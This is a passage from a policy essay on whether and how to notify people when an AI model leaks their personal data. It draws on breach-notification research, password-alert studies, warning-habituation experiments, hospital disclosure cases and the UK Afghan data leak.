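News coverage doesn't reach everyone. *What breach?* (Bhagavatula, Bauer and Kapadia, 2021) examined the web browsing of 303 people and found that only 16 percent had visited any page about any of six large, widely publicized incidents. One was the Equifax breach, which affected nearly everyone with an Equifax credit report. Browsing records miss television, conversations and headlines that people read without clicking, which may explain why the Equifax interviewees were so much more aware. Still, few people seem to have read enough to learn what they should do.

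Breach notices can be hard to understand. *You 'Might' Be Affected* (Zou, Danino and colleagues, 2019) analyzed notices sent to consumers and found that they often required advanced reading skills and obscured the risks. A 2007 study cited by Romanosky and colleagues found that very few letters specified which of the recipient's data had been compromised or whom to call for help.

In 2026, CBS News' *What to do if you get a data breach notice from Conduent* reported the Identity Theft Resource Center's finding that many notices still don't make clear what people should do next. By then, far more people were getting them. In a survey of 1,040 consumers by the center, 80 percent had received a notice in the previous 12 months, compared with 26 percent in RAND's survey a decade earlier. The two surveys may have reached different kinds of people, but sampling differences are unlikely to explain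 the whole increase.

### A warning with one clear action

The most encouraging results come from Password Checkup, a Chrome extension Google released in February 2019 that warned people as they logged in. *Protecting accounts from credential stuffing with password breach alerting* (Thomas, Pullman and colleagues, 2019) describes how it worked and what its users did.

The tool addressed an attack in which thieves steal usernames and passwords from one website and try them on many others, because people often reuse passwords. Criminals can buy or download billions of stolen username and password combinations, but account owners usually don't know that theirs are among them.

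Whenever a user logged in to a website, the extension checked the username and password against a central collection of stolen combinations. The check used cryptography so that Google didn't learn the password. If the combination was in the collection, the extension warned the user and told them to change the password.

About 670,000 people used the extension during the study, from February 5 to March 4, 2019. It checked 21 million logins and flagged more than 316,000 of them, or 1.5 percent, according to The Next Web (2019). Users changed their password after 26 percent of the warnings, and 94 percent of the new passwords were at least as strong as the old ones. They told the extension to ignore another 25.7 percent of the warnings. For nearly half of the warnings, they neither changed the password nor permanently dismissed the alert.

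Password Checkup's response rate of one in four, reached in under a month, is high by the standards of this research. In the study of 63 people with breached accounts, 13 percent changed their passwords within three months.

This warning was easier to act on than a letter. It concerned one password that the user had just typed, and it appeared while they were on the website where they could change it. A new password made the stolen one useless there. Users didn't have to judge their risk of fraud or choose among five precautions.

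The comparison is not entirely fair, though, because the Google figure is a share of warnings rather than of people. Google's users had also chosen to install a security tool, so they were probably more careful than average, as bit-tech notes. Without a control group, the study can't show how many of them would have changed their passwords anyway.

It may have been reasonable to ignore some of the warnings. Sophos reports that reuse was rarest on government and finance sites, at 0.2 and 0.3 percent, and most common on entertainment sites, at 6.3 percent. Someone might not care who logs in to an old video account. *Protecting Accounts from Credential Stuffing* (Wright and Mooney, 2020) describes how Google later built the feature into Chrome so that people no longer had to seek it out.

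A more recent randomized trial confirms that warnings can change behavior, within limits. In *Encouraging Users to Change Breached Passwords Using the Protection Motivation Theory*, Zou, Le and colleagues (2025) tested different versions of a breach notice on 1,386 people. Some versions explained the danger, some explained how to deal with it, and some did both. Explaining the danger made people more likely to say they would change their password, but only doing both made them more likely to change it. The researchers conclude that better wording is useful but not enough.

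In an extended version of their study, Mayer and colleagues followed up with participants and also found that many who had said they would protect themselves hadn't done so. Surveys that ask people what they would do after a breach are therefore likely to overstate the benefit of notifying them.

### What might carry over to AI models

None of these studies involved an AI model, so applying their findings to model leaks requires inference. That inference is weakest for self-protection, because the best results depended on a remedy that is usually unavailable to people whose data a model has leaked.

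The woman in case A can change the mobile number that a chatbot gives to strangers, but only with some trouble, and someone whose home address leaked would have to move. The patient in case B has no such remedy after a hospital's model showed their clinic notes to the wrong employee. If three in four password warnings didn't lead to a new password, even fewer people will probably act on a letter that offers a harder or less effective remedy.

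Timing is a problem too. *Nudging Users to Change Breached Passwords Using the Protection Motivation Theory* (2024), an earlier version of the randomized trial, suggests warning people when they next log in to the affected account. The hospital could similarly tell the patient at her next appointment. The developer in case A can't count on such an occasion, because the woman may never use its chatbot.

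A notice can still be valuable even if few recipients act on it. Suppose one in 1,000 people whose addresses a chatbot reveals is hiding from a violent former partner. She would barely affect the results of a study of how many recipients took action, but the warning could matter more to her than to all the other recipients combined.

After a model leak, the most effective remedy is often one that only the developer can apply. If a chatbot gives out a woman's phone number, the developer can block it without waiting for her to read a letter. This weakens the case for notifying people so that they can protect themselves, since a rule requiring the developer to fix the leak would protect her even if she never heard about it. But she may know things the developer doesn't, such as that the chatbot also gives out her sister's address, or that she is in danger and needs the fix today.

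*Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable* (2026), which draws ethical lessons from research on the preprint server arXiv, considers the similar problem of exposed data that is practically impossible to remove. It advises researchers to weigh what people could gain from knowing against the time a notice may take and the distress it may cause. Not telling them avoids that burden but also rules out any remedy they might have found.

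Deterrence could carry over better to AI models because it depends on publicity, not on recipients taking action. That publicity could push developers to remove contact details and repeated passages from their data before training.

But the evidence that publicity deters ordinary companies is mixed, and the threat of losing customers would be weaker here. Customers may leave a bank that loses their data. The woman in case A isn't the developer's customer, so she can't take her business elsewhere, and the chatbot's users may not care much about a stranger's phone number. Pressure would have to come mainly from regulators, journalists and investors. Kesari's finding that notice to regulators did more than the basic duty to notify individuals is therefore especially relevant, although the study can't show why.

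A duty to notify could also discourage developers from looking for leaks. Outsiders often discover ordinary breaches without the company's help, for instance when criminals offer the data for sale. A memorized phone number may stay hidden unless the developer tests for it, and a developer that must announce whatever it finds has a reason to test less. A duty to notify would therefore work better alongside a duty to test, such as the one France's CNIL describes for models that show warning signs.

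The studies provide the least evidence on whether notices meet a person's claim to know what has happened to their information. They measure thefts, credit freezes and new passwords, so a letter that someone reads but doesn't act on counts as a failure, even though it may have met that claim. By the same standard, the people in Mayer and colleagues' study who hadn't heard about most of their breaches had lost something, even if they would have done nothing with the news.

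## Notification fatigue and the threshold for telling people

A common argument against new kinds of notice is that people already get too many. It assumes that people receive many notices, pay less attention to each one as the number grows, and would act more often if companies sent fewer. Good evidence shows that notices are numerous and that repeated computer warnings lose their effect. The claim that people would respond better to fewer breach letters rests mostly on an analogy with those warnings. None of the studies below involved a model leak.

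### How many notices people get

The Identity Theft Resource Center's *Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace* (2026) reports 471.2 million victim notices in the first half of 2026, compared with 297.5 million in all of 2025. More than half, about 275 million, came from a single attack on Canvas, a learning platform used by schools. The total counts reported victims, so it doesn't show how many people received or opened a letter.

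Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026), which draws on filings with state agencies and the federal health department, counts at least 343 million people affected in the same six months. Without Canvas, the first count falls to about 196 million and the second to about 68 million, so the two organizations' counts for all other breaches differ almost threefold. The totals also don't rise steadily from year to year. The Identity Theft Resource Center counted 1.37 billion notices in 2024, and its initial figure for 2025 was the lowest since 2014.

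The center's consumer survey better shows what one person experiences. Nearly 40 percent of respondents said they had received three to five notices in the past year. That is enough to be tiresome, but far fewer than the warnings people see in experiments on fatigue.

### What repetition does to attention

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something they encounter repeatedly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at computer security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply after the second exposure and kept falling with further ones.

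In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned 15 people on five consecutive days and tracked their eye movements. Their eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention recovered only partly overnight.

People can look at a warning less and still obey it, so the researchers also ran a field experiment. For three weeks, 102 students installed apps on their own phones from an app store that they believed had no connection to the study. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as recording audio at any time. The students rejected 87 percent of the risky apps at the start and 64 percent at the end. The rate fell to 55 percent among students who always saw the same design, but only to 76 percent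 among those who saw the design change repeatedly. Both groups saw the same kinds of permission request, so the gap suggests that people pay less attention to a warning when its design stays the same.

The students saw about five warnings a day, or roughly 70 in three weeks. In the researchers' statistical model, each additional warning in the unchanging design lowered the odds of rejecting a risky app by a little under 3 percent. If breach letters had the same effect, five of them would lower a response rate of 89 percent to about 87.5 percent, and it would take dozens to lower it substantially.

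This comparison could overstate or understate the fatigue that breach letters cause. Letters usually arrive weeks apart, which leaves more time for attention to recover. But the brain scans showed a steep drop after a single repetition, and breach letters tend to look alike.

### Whether fewer notices would get more response

Lenard and Rubin warned in *An Economic Analysis of Notification Requirements for Data Security Breaches* (2005) that overly broad notice rules might leave consumers "inured" to notification letters. This was a prediction, since only 13 states had notification laws at the time.

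In a 2014 online experiment that Vance and colleagues summarize, researchers showed people the same dialog box at four different frequencies and then changed its message. Showing the box more often cut the proportion of people who noticed the change immediately to a third. This supports the idea that less repetition preserves attention, but the experiment took place in one session and measured whether people noticed a change, not whether they would freeze their credit after reading a letter.

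Sending fewer breach notices might also do little to reduce fatigue if people are tired of messages in general. Vance and colleagues cite an analysis of 40,191 Android users who got an average of nearly 26 phone notifications a day. Two fewer breach letters a year would hardly change the total number of messages people get.

Kesari's counterintuitive result for laws that cover even low-risk breaches is consistent with fatigue but doesn't establish it.

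People may also ignore notices because the notices offer nothing useful. In *ITRC Reports Record Number of U.S. Data Breaches in 2025*, Lopez lists the reasons survey respondents gave for doing nothing after receiving a notice. Fatigue was the most common, at 48.3 percent, but 46.1 percent felt helpless, 41.6 percent thought the breach wasn't serious and 36 percent suspected a scam. Many evidently gave more than one reason. Checkbook's *Don’t Ignore All Those Data Breach Notices Companies Send You* (2026) describes the helpless group as people who felt they could do nothing to protect their information.

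Sending fewer notices might help people who are tired of them, but it wouldn't help people who can't use the ones they get. Many notices are uninformative. In the first half of 2026, only 24 percent explained how the attack had happened, the lowest share the Identity Theft Resource Center has recorded.

Some older evidence suggests that useless notices are a bigger problem than fatigue. Few people accepted ChoicePoint's offer of free credit monitoring in 2005, and fatigue can hardly explain this, since breach letters were new to almost everyone. Lenard and Rubin calculate from a federal survey that only 14 percent of identity theft victims asked for a fraud alert on their credit file. Google's password warnings, which offered one easy remedy, got a better response, but they went to different people about different data, so the comparison is only suggestive.

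An experiment could test whether people ignore notices because they get too many or because the notices aren't useful. Some people would get one notice in a year and others six, and half of each group would get notices with a specific, easy remedy. If fatigue is the main problem, people should respond less to their sixth notice than others do to their only one, even when the remedy is good. If uselessness is the main problem, responses should depend much more on the remedy than on the number of notices. A cheaper study could take one real breach letter and compare recipients who had received several others that year with recipients who had received no others, although people whose data leaks often may differ in other ways.

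### A rule for valuing a notice

Even a reader who isn't tired of notices has to spend time on each one. A letter about a small risk can therefore cost its readers more than it saves them. A simple rule estimates how much protection it provides:

Protective value = chance of misuse × loss from misuse × chance the reader acts × share of the loss averted

Lenard and Rubin made an early version of this calculation. They took an estimate attributed to Visa that criminals use 2 percent of compromised cards and multiplied it by a cost of about $1,000 per victim, which gives an expected cost of $20 per compromised card. They halved this to $10 because thieves can use the data before a notice arrives. A second method, based on the cost of identity theft across the population, gave $7.50.

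They had no way to measure how many recipients would act, so they didn't adjust for people who do nothing, and they acknowledged that their figures were probably too high as a result. If one recipient in ten acted, the $10 would fall to $1, less than the $2 they cited as the cost of sending a letter.

The table applies the full rule to two examples. The 26 percent comes from Thomas and colleagues, who found that this share of Google's password warnings led to a new password. The other inputs are invented.

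| | Exposed phone number | Exposed password |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of misuse | 2% | 20% |
| Loss from misuse | $500 | $500 |
| Chance the reader acts | 10% | 26% |
| Share of the loss averted | 30% | 90% |
| Protective value | $0.30 | $23.40 |

A notice that takes five minutes to read costs the reader about $1.67 if their time is worth $20 an hour. The password notice is worth 14 times that. The phone notice costs more than five times what it saves and would break even only if the chance of misuse were about 11 percent.

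The loss is uncertain too. In Lenard and Rubin's figures, misuse of an existing account cost the victim $385 on average, including the value of lost time, while fraud involving new accounts cost $2,080. Even at the higher loss, the phone notice would be worth $1.25, less than the value of the time it takes to read.

In case A, a chatbot gives a stranger a woman's mobile number. Notifying her is worth less if the developer has already blocked the chatbot from giving out the number, because she has less left to prevent. But if the chatbot has given her number to dozens of people looking for a pharmacy, the chance of trouble is well above 2 percent.

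### What the rule leaves out

Rare but severe harm is hard to see in an average. Suppose that one in 1,000 people whose numbers leak is hiding from a violent former partner, and that the leak gives each person in hiding a 1 percent chance of a serious attack. Suppose also that an attack does harm equivalent to $1 million, that half of the people in hiding would act on a warning, and that acting would avert half the harm.

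Added value per notice = 0.001 × 0.01 × $1,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.5 = $2.50

This addition raises the value of the phone notice from $0.30 to $2.80, which is more than the cost of the time spent reading it. Any dollar figure for an attack is crude, but leaving it out treats the harm as zero. Lenard and Rubin recommend aiming notices at the people most at risk. A bank may be able to do that, but the developer in case A doesn't know who is in hiding.

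The rule also ignores a person's claim to be told. The patient in case B can prevent almost none of the loss once a hospital employee has seen her notes, so under the rule, telling her has almost no value. But it would be strange to conclude that the hospital may keep quiet.

Deterrence is also missing, and it may matter more for model leaks than for stolen cards. Lenard and Rubin argue that businesses already have strong reasons to protect data because they bear about $50 billion of the $55 billion annual cost of identity theft. The developer in case A loses nothing when the woman gets unwanted calls, so a duty to tell her would give it a reason to care about those calls.

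However, each notice may make people pay less attention to the next. In the password example, each percentage point in the reader's chance of acting is worth $0.90. If an earlier phone notice lowered that chance by one point, the loss would be three times the phone notice's benefit. The size of this effect is unknown for letters, and the sender has little reason to consider it because the loss falls on another company's customers.

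### When the company that leaked sets the threshold

A threshold can spare people pointless letters, but the company that leaked the data has a conflict of interest if it decides whether the leak meets the threshold. The company pays for the letters and suffers the bad publicity, while the letters protect other people.

Without lying, a company can justify not notifying someone by choosing a low estimate of the chance of misuse. Hardly anyone outside the company could prove the estimate wrong. Suppose a leaked diagnosis has a 5 percent chance of being misused, misuse would cause a $1,000 loss, and a person who reads the notice has a 20 percent chance of acting on it, which would avert 30 percent of the loss. The notice is worth $3.00, more than the $1.67 it costs to read. If the company estimates the chance of misuse at 2 percent instead, the value drops to $1.20 and it sends nothing.

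In 2014 and 2015, 39 US states let a company stay silent about a breach if it judged that customers were unlikely to come to harm. *Estimating the size of the iceberg from its tip* (Bisogni, Asghari and van Eeten, 2017) found 21 percent fewer publicly reported breaches in those states than in the others, after allowing for differences in industry and in other parts of the laws. The 95 percent confidence interval was 3 to 35 percent.

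Some of the missing breaches may have been harmless, the kind the exemption is meant to cover, but the study can't determine how many. It also assumes that companies in the same industry are equally likely to suffer a breach in every state.

The other results suggest that outside scrutiny increases reporting. States where companies also had to notify credit reporting agencies had 34 percent more reported breaches, and states where the Attorney General published the letters had 43 percent more. Publishing the letters itself makes more breaches public, which accounts for part of the second figure. Caps on penalties and a right for customers to sue made no significant difference.

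Missing evidence can also help a company avoid notifying people. *Australia has a cybercrime under-reporting problem* quotes the country's privacy regulator as saying several organizations hit by ransomware had decided they didn't have to notify anyone because of a "lack of evidence" that the attackers had accessed or taken data. An organization with poor records would reach that conclusion more easily than one with good records.

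The same problem would arise with model leaks. A developer that deletes its chatbot's logs after a day can truthfully say it has no evidence that the woman's number reached anyone. US health privacy law avoids this problem by presuming a breach.

Regulators could narrow the company's discretion by setting some of the inputs themselves, such as a standard chance of misuse for each type of data. The common list of high-risk circumstances in the EU's proposed reform could serve a similar purpose. A high threshold for letters to individuals is also easier to defend if companies must still report the cases below it to a regulator, as the GDPR now requires for all but the lowest risks.

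### Everyone in the training data or only confirmed cases

The broadest possible duty would require a developer to write to everyone whose personal data was in its training set. The following figures are calculated from assumed numbers and are not estimates for any real model.

Suppose a web-scale training set contains contact details for 500 million people, and the developer could somehow find a current address for each of them. At the 2005 figure of $2 a letter, the mailing would cost $1 billion. If each person spent five minutes reading the letter, the total would be about 42 million hours, worth $833 million at $20 an hour.

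Most of these letters would concern details that the model can't reproduce. Makhlouf and colleagues' tests on Enron emails recovered about one in 600 of the addresses that occurred only once in training. If the same share applied here, about 833,000 people's details would be recoverable. Even if a letter to each of them were worth the full $0.30 from the phone illustration, the whole mailing would provide only about $250,000 of protection.

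This mailing would also exceed the 471.2 million victim notices that the Identity Theft Resource Center counted in half a year. Other developers train on much the same web pages. If ten of them each released new models twice a year and wrote to everyone each time, a person would get 20 nearly identical letters a year. The experiments on habituation suggest that this repetition would make people less likely to notice the one letter that matters.

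If someone outside the company has demonstrably obtained 1,000 people's details from the model, and the developer writes only to those people, postage would cost $2,000 and reading time about $1,670. Checking the records and finding the right people would probably cost far more than either, but the total would still be tiny compared with the cost of writing to 500 million people.

Each of these letters would provide only $0.30 of protection, or $300 in total, so preventing fraud would not justify even the small mailing. But the chance of misuse is probably higher than 2 percent once a stranger has the number. At 20 percent, each letter would be worth $3.00, which covers the reading time but not the postage as well. The stronger reason to send the letters is that they are specific. Telling someone "A chatbot gave your number to a stranger" satisfies their claim to know much better than telling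 them "your data may have been among the pages we collected".

Notifying only people whose cases are confirmed is therefore the better rule for individual notices, but it has a serious gap. In this example, 832,000 people with recoverable details would not be told. The developer also influences how many cases are confirmed, because it decides how long to keep its logs and how thoroughly to search them, so the rule needs a minimum standard for testing and record-keeping, preferably one that an outsider checks.

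When people's details have turned up only in the developer's own tests, fixing the problem helps them more than notifying them does, unless the developer finds in its logs that a user has already seen the details.

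## How a notice can harm the person it is meant to help

A letter about a leaked phone number takes most recipients a few minutes to deal with, but a notice does some people more harm. It can frighten them about something that never happens, draw attackers to the data, reveal a secret to whoever opens the envelope, or make a fraudster's fake notice look believable. The best evidence on frightened recipients comes from hospitals and blood services that have written to patients and donors about small risks of disease.

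### Worry from the leak and worry from the letter

People who learn that others have their private data are often upset, no matter who tells them. *Cybersecurity*, an article on digital mental health care, lists anger, anxiety, fear, isolation and embarrassment among the reactions of victims of computer misuse. It adds that a leak of therapy records can cause trouble between people, such as when a patient has named an abuser in a session.

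American courts have mostly refused to compensate people for this kind of distress, and most dismiss data-breach lawsuits because the plaintiffs haven't shown harm. In *Risk and Anxiety*, the law professors Daniel Solove and Danielle Citron argue that anxiety about a breach is itself a harm. They note that courts already compensate emotional distress without financial loss in other privacy cases, and suggest that courts could ask whether a reasonable person would be anxious given the type of data and the chance of misuse. On this view, the organization that exposed the data is responsible for the anxiety, even if the anxiety began when the notice arrived.

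That settles who is to blame but not whether sending the letter was a good idea. Suppose a chatbot has revealed the phone numbers of 1,000 people, 20 of whom will suffer some misuse, and half of those who get a letter will worry. If everyone gets a letter, 500 people will worry, and about 490 of them would otherwise have felt nothing, because only the 20 would ever have had a reason to be upset.

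But those 490 people are worried about something true. Their worry counts against the letter only if it is out of proportion to the risk or if a better letter would have avoided it. *Donor notification of permanent deferral*, a study of blood donors in Mexico, describes avoidable worry. Staff phoned donors to say that "something" had turned up in their initial test results and told them nothing more until they came in. All the donors reported strong emotions after the call, including fear, crying and anxiety. They had no diagnosis yet, so the vague call must account for much of what they felt. A developer that wrote "your personal information may have been involved in an incident" could expect a milder version of the same reaction.

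### Hospitals that wrote to their patients

In 2004 the University of Washington Medical Center in Seattle discovered that a faulty disinfection machine had exposed about 600 patients to possible infection from endoscopes. Scientists thought the risk was minuscule, but the hospital wrote to all the patients, and the story made the front page of The Seattle Times. According to *Large-scale adverse events deserve disclosure, study says* (O'Reilly, 2010), the hospital found no infections from the event and no patient sued.

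Four years later, researchers asked 266 of these patients what they had thought of the letter. Prouty, Foglia and Gallagher (2013) report in *Patients' experiences with disclosure of a large-scale adverse event* that 98 percent of those who replied thought the hospital was right to tell them, although 64 percent had been somewhat or very concerned about their health. Sixty percent said their impression of the hospital's honesty had improved. Ninety-four percent were in favor of being told about low-risk errors in general, and 28 percent agreed that such notices would make them anxious.

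The 98 percent approval rate may be too high, because it covers only the 127 people who replied. If everyone who didn't reply had disapproved, approval would have been about 47 percent. That is very unlikely, but people who found the letter distressing may have been less willing to fill in a survey about it. The patients also answered after four years in which nothing had happened to them.

In *Disclose mistakes that affect multiple patients* (2010), Denise Dudzinski, a bioethicist at the same university, and three colleagues examined 20 events of this kind and concluded that hospitals should disclose almost all of them. They argue that serious harm to a few patients probably outweighs temporary worry spread over many, although administrators tend to think that a letter can only worry people if hardly anyone was hurt. They also point out that hospitals accept a duty to tell a single patient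 about an error, and see no reason why that duty shouldn't apply when the error affects a thousand.

The Veterans Health Administration, which runs the US government's hospitals for former soldiers, has a 2008 policy that recommends disclosure if one in 1,000 patients could suffer a significant effect on their health. At that threshold, a hospital accepts that it may worry up to 999 other patients in order to warn the one who could be affected.

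The argument is hardest to apply to prion diseases, such as Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, which surgical instruments can carry between patients even after normal sterilization. Doctors cannot diagnose these diseases before death, so a patient who is told about a possible exposure gets frightening news and cannot find out whether they are infected. Dudzinski says the duty to tell the patient still holds, because the patient may want to know, later brain surgery could add to the risk, and a test or treatment may become available.

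Telling people about a risk can cause distress that lasts for years. In 2005 the blood service in England wrote to 101 donors because someone who had received their blood later developed variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease. *Blood donor notification of variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease risk* (Reynolds, Yawitch and colleagues, 2023) reports on a survey of the donors four years later, which 56 of 90 completed. Half were still worried about the letter, 44 percent were still upset, and ten people felt depressed. Thirty percent were unsure whether they had the disease. Earlier interviews had not detected this lasting anxiety.

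The Seattle and English surveys asked different questions about very different dangers, so their percentages aren't comparable. Still, the donors may plausibly have kept worrying because nobody can resolve their uncertainty. Reynolds and colleagues conclude that people in this position need continuing support, which a single letter can't provide.

Poor execution can also make distress worse. *Evaluating the implementation of a national disclosure policy for large-scale adverse events* (Maguire, Bokhour and colleagues, 2016) is based on 97 interviews about nine events at veterans' hospitals, each affecting between 168 and 6,805 patients. Many patients saw the story in the news before their letter came. Some hospitals had to send more letters because they had missed people or found the problem was bigger than they thought. Patients who went for a test said the two-week wait for results made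 them more anxious. Some lost trust in the hospital, while others said hearing about the mistake increased their trust. The interviews may understate the distress, because some hospital directors were reluctant to let researchers approach patients who were still recovering from the event.

### Where the comparison with medicine fails

A patient who gets an endoscope letter can take a blood test, and for most people a negative result ends the matter. A person whose phone number a chatbot has revealed has no similar way to find out who has the number or whether they will use it. In that respect she is more like the English blood donors than the Seattle patients, although the danger she faces is usually far smaller than a fatal brain disease.

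If the developer has kept its logs, it can offer something close to a test result by telling the woman in case A whether the chatbot gave her number to anyone else. The nearest thing to a treatment is a filter that blocks the number. A letter that came with both would probably cause less lasting worry than one that came with neither, though nobody seems to have tested this with a model leak.

Hospitals also have a continuing relationship with the people they write to. They can run a phone line and ask patients to come in, as the hospital in case B could with the patient whose notes leaked. When a developer writes to someone who has never used its product, that person gets bad news from a company they have no relationship with.

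### The right not to know

Some people would rather not hear news they can't act on. The Council of Europe's 1997 convention on human rights and biomedicine protects a person's wish not to receive information about their health. The issue became practical when laboratories began sequencing whole genomes and finding dangerous variants they hadn't been looking for. In 2013 the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics recommended that laboratories check 56 genes and report what they found, without giving patients a choice. After strong objections, it changed its advice in 2014 so that patients could decline.

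Defenders of the right not to know point out that nobody can unlearn a test result, and that some results come with no treatment. Critics reply that people can't sensibly refuse information if they have no idea what it is, and that a finding may also matter to their relatives. Doctors face a similar dilemma when they discover that someone may have caught an infection from a transfusion years earlier. *Ethical Aspects of Blood Donors and the Recipients of Their Blood* describes doctors as unsure whether to tell a patient who doesn't have long to live.

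Most people seem to cope with such news, but some do not. *The prodromal individuals’ perspective on active recruitment for early detection of α-synucleinopathies* questioned people who had been told they had a raised risk of Parkinson's disease. Of these, 62.5 percent reported no change in their psychological state, 15.3 percent felt better and 22.2 percent felt worse. About half of those who reported a change attributed it to the study. They had all agreed to take part in research, so they were probably better prepared for the news than someone who receives an unexpected notice.

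The right not to know applies poorly to most model leaks. A genetic finding gives people new information about themselves. The patient in case B already knows her diagnosis, and would learn from a letter that somebody else knows it too. Not telling her spares her worry, but she may then deal with colleagues, neighbors or relatives who know more than she thinks.

A notice can reveal medical information that the person didn't know. Clinic notes can contain a suspicion that the doctor never mentioned, or a parent's hereditary disease, and a letter quoting the leaked passage could be a distressing way to find out. A hospital could ask patients in advance what they want to be told, as genetics clinics now do, but a developer that scrapes the web can't.

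### Telling people before the leak is fixed

A public announcement that a model reveals private data may prompt people to try to extract it. It can also make what they extract more credible. Most strings that look like personal records in a model's output are guesses or inventions, so a stranger who extracts a diagnosis has little reason to believe it. Once a hospital has confirmed that its model memorized real clinic notes, the stranger has much more reason to believe the diagnosis.

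These are good reasons to fix a leak before publicizing it, but they apply much less to a private letter. Suppose the chatbot in case A gives out the woman's number twice a day, and the developer needs ten days to build and test a filter. If the developer writes only to her, 20 strangers get the number during that time, the same as if it had told nobody, but she has ten extra days to protect herself. If it announces the leak publicly and curious users triple the rate, 60 strangers get the number.

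Under the recitals to the EU's GDPR, which explain the law's purposes, an immediate risk calls for telling people promptly, while the need to stop a continuing breach may justify taking longer. A developer could therefore defend a short wait, but would have to explain why telling the affected person privately would have interfered with the repair.

A larger mailing is harder to keep private, because some of ten thousand recipients will talk to a journalist. In the events that Maguire and colleagues studied, news often got out before hospitals had finished preparing their letters, partly because several layers of management had to approve them. A developer planning a large mailing should assume that the leak will become public on the first day and have the filter ready by then.

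If the developer of an open model has to fix a leak before notifying people, it may never notify them, because it can't repair the copies on other people's computers. Security researchers deal with slow repairs by setting a time limit, such as the 90 days that Nasr and colleagues gave OpenAI before publishing their attack on ChatGPT. The developer could write to the affected people immediately and leave the model's name and the successful prompts out of any public statement until the limit expires. That would protect people only temporarily, and it would keep the model's users from learning that they had a problem.

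In an extreme recent case, which did not involve AI, the UK government tried to keep a leak secret to protect its victims. In February 2022, someone at the Ministry of Defence disclosed a dataset on about 18,800 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain, many of whom feared reprisals from the Taliban. The ministry found out in August 2023, when an anonymous user posted some of the applicants' details on Facebook. The government then obtained a court order that barred anyone from even mentioning that the order existed. PoliticsHome's *Defence Secretary "Deeply Uncomfortable" With Super Injunction Over Afghan Data Leak* reports that ministers' reason was that publicity would make the Taliban more likely to get the data.

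In *The Independent Policy Review*, which the government commissioned from him, Rimmer (2025), a retired official, agreed that publicity "would inevitably raise interest in acquiring" the dataset. But he also thought the Taliban were likely to want it because of the government's unprecedented efforts to protect it. Anyone who learns of secrecy on that scale can infer that the data is valuable. Rimmer also concluded that the dataset was unlikely to change the danger to most people listed in it, since the Taliban already had the former government's records and local communities often knew who had worked for whom.

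### Letters that reveal a secret

Membership inference can expose a fact about a person without reproducing any record. KC and colleagues point out that when a model is trained on hospital data, anyone who learns that a person's record was used also learns that the person was a patient. Anyone who reads a letter notifying the person of the leak can learn the same fact without any technical skill.

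A notice in an envelope from a general hospital reveals little to the recipient's family, but one from an addiction or fertility clinic may reveal what she has kept from them. *Genetic Testing in Prion Disease*, a study of people from families with an inherited prion disease, found that most felt their family history should not be revealed to everyone. Several had not told their own doctors. Neither of the two carriers with children had told their children, and one could not accept the idea of the children hearing about their risk from someone else. A child who saw a breach notice could learn of the risk before the parent had decided to tell them.

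A mailed notice can reveal private information. In July 2017 the American health insurer Aetna wrote to about 12,000 customers in envelopes with large windows, through which relatives, roommates and neighbors could read that the letter concerned HIV medication. Aetna sent the letters as part of settling earlier lawsuits over the privacy of customers who took HIV drugs. It later agreed to pay about $17 million over the envelopes.

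A notice that goes to the wrong person is a new leak. The developer in case A might text the leaked number after the phone company has given it to someone else, who would then learn the woman's name and that she once posted on the forum. A misaddressed notice from the hospital in case B would disclose that a named person was a patient. Since US health privacy law presumes that an improper disclosure is a breach, the hospital might then have to notify the patient of that disclosure too.

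Putting fewer details in the letter limits this damage but makes the letter less useful to the person it is meant for. The danger is greatest when the data is sensitive and the sender is unsure it has the right person. A phone call in which the hospital first checks who is speaking is then safer than a letter, and patients seem to prefer it. Most of the veterans Maguire and colleagues interviewed would have preferred a call first, rather than a certified letter. One liked getting a call because it kept him from being "shocked about getting AIDS or something".

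### Fake notices

Like fraud, breach notices rely on people trusting an unexpected message and acting quickly. In February 2015 the health insurer Anthem disclosed that hackers had taken records on nearly 79 million people. Within days, fraudsters were sending emails in Anthem's name that offered free credit monitoring through a link. Anthem had to tell its customers that it would contact them only by post.

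Companies can make it easier for criminals to imitate them. After its 2017 breach, Equifax put its advice on a new website instead of its usual one. A software engineer, Nick Sweeting, built a copy at a very similar address to show how easily a criminal could do so. Equifax then tweeted the copy's address to several customers.

A model leak would be even more useful to fraudsters than either of these ordinary breaches, because almost anyone could believe that an AI company had scraped their details from the web. After the Anthem breach, someone who had never been a customer might have realized the email was fake, but a person who gets a message about a chatbot has no such clue and no account to check.

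Genuine notices could make people easier to scam. A developer that isn't sure it has found the right person may ask the recipient to confirm a name, an old address or a date of birth. This is a sensible way to check for a match, but it teaches people to give personal data to unfamiliar companies that contact them unexpectedly. Careful people will refuse, just as many people already ignore breach notices because they suspect a scam.

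Once a leak is in the news, fraudsters can send people fake notices whether or not the company sends real ones, so the company can't prevent this by staying silent. If it has told the public how it will contact people and what it will never ask for, recipients can at least compare a suspicious message with that information.

### When silence also suits the company

These harms are all real, and they give a company a respectable reason to keep quiet about a mistake it would rather not publicize. That reason may be valid even though the company benefits from silence, but the benefit justifies asking for evidence.

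The Afghan case shows that secrecy meant to protect people can continue long after the facts stop supporting it. The court order lasted almost two years. When Mr Justice Chamberlain lifted it in July 2025, he said that Rimmer's review had "fundamentally undermined the evidential basis" for it, The Independent reported. Holly Bancroft later reported in the same newspaper that the government had admitted the information that led the judge to lift the order was available the year before. The judge also said the order had created a "scrutiny vacuum", according to The New Arab's *How a UK data leak put thousands of Afghans at risk*. In August 2026 MPs on the Defence Committee blamed "prolonged secrecy", among other failings, for turning the breach into a wider failure of governance, according to Civil Service World's *MoD Afghan data breach was a 'foreseeable systemic failure', MPs find* (2026).

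The delay left people on the list unaware that their details had leaked. Larisa Brown, a journalist who had campaigned for Afghans to come to Britain, told a House of Commons committee that she had been talking to people she knew might be on it. The Independent reported that the Taliban are believed to have killed at least 17 people named in the dataset, 14 of them after the leak. Nobody can say whether a warning would have saved any of them. Rimmer found it extremely difficult to establish why particular people had been killed, and many would have had few ways to act on a warning.

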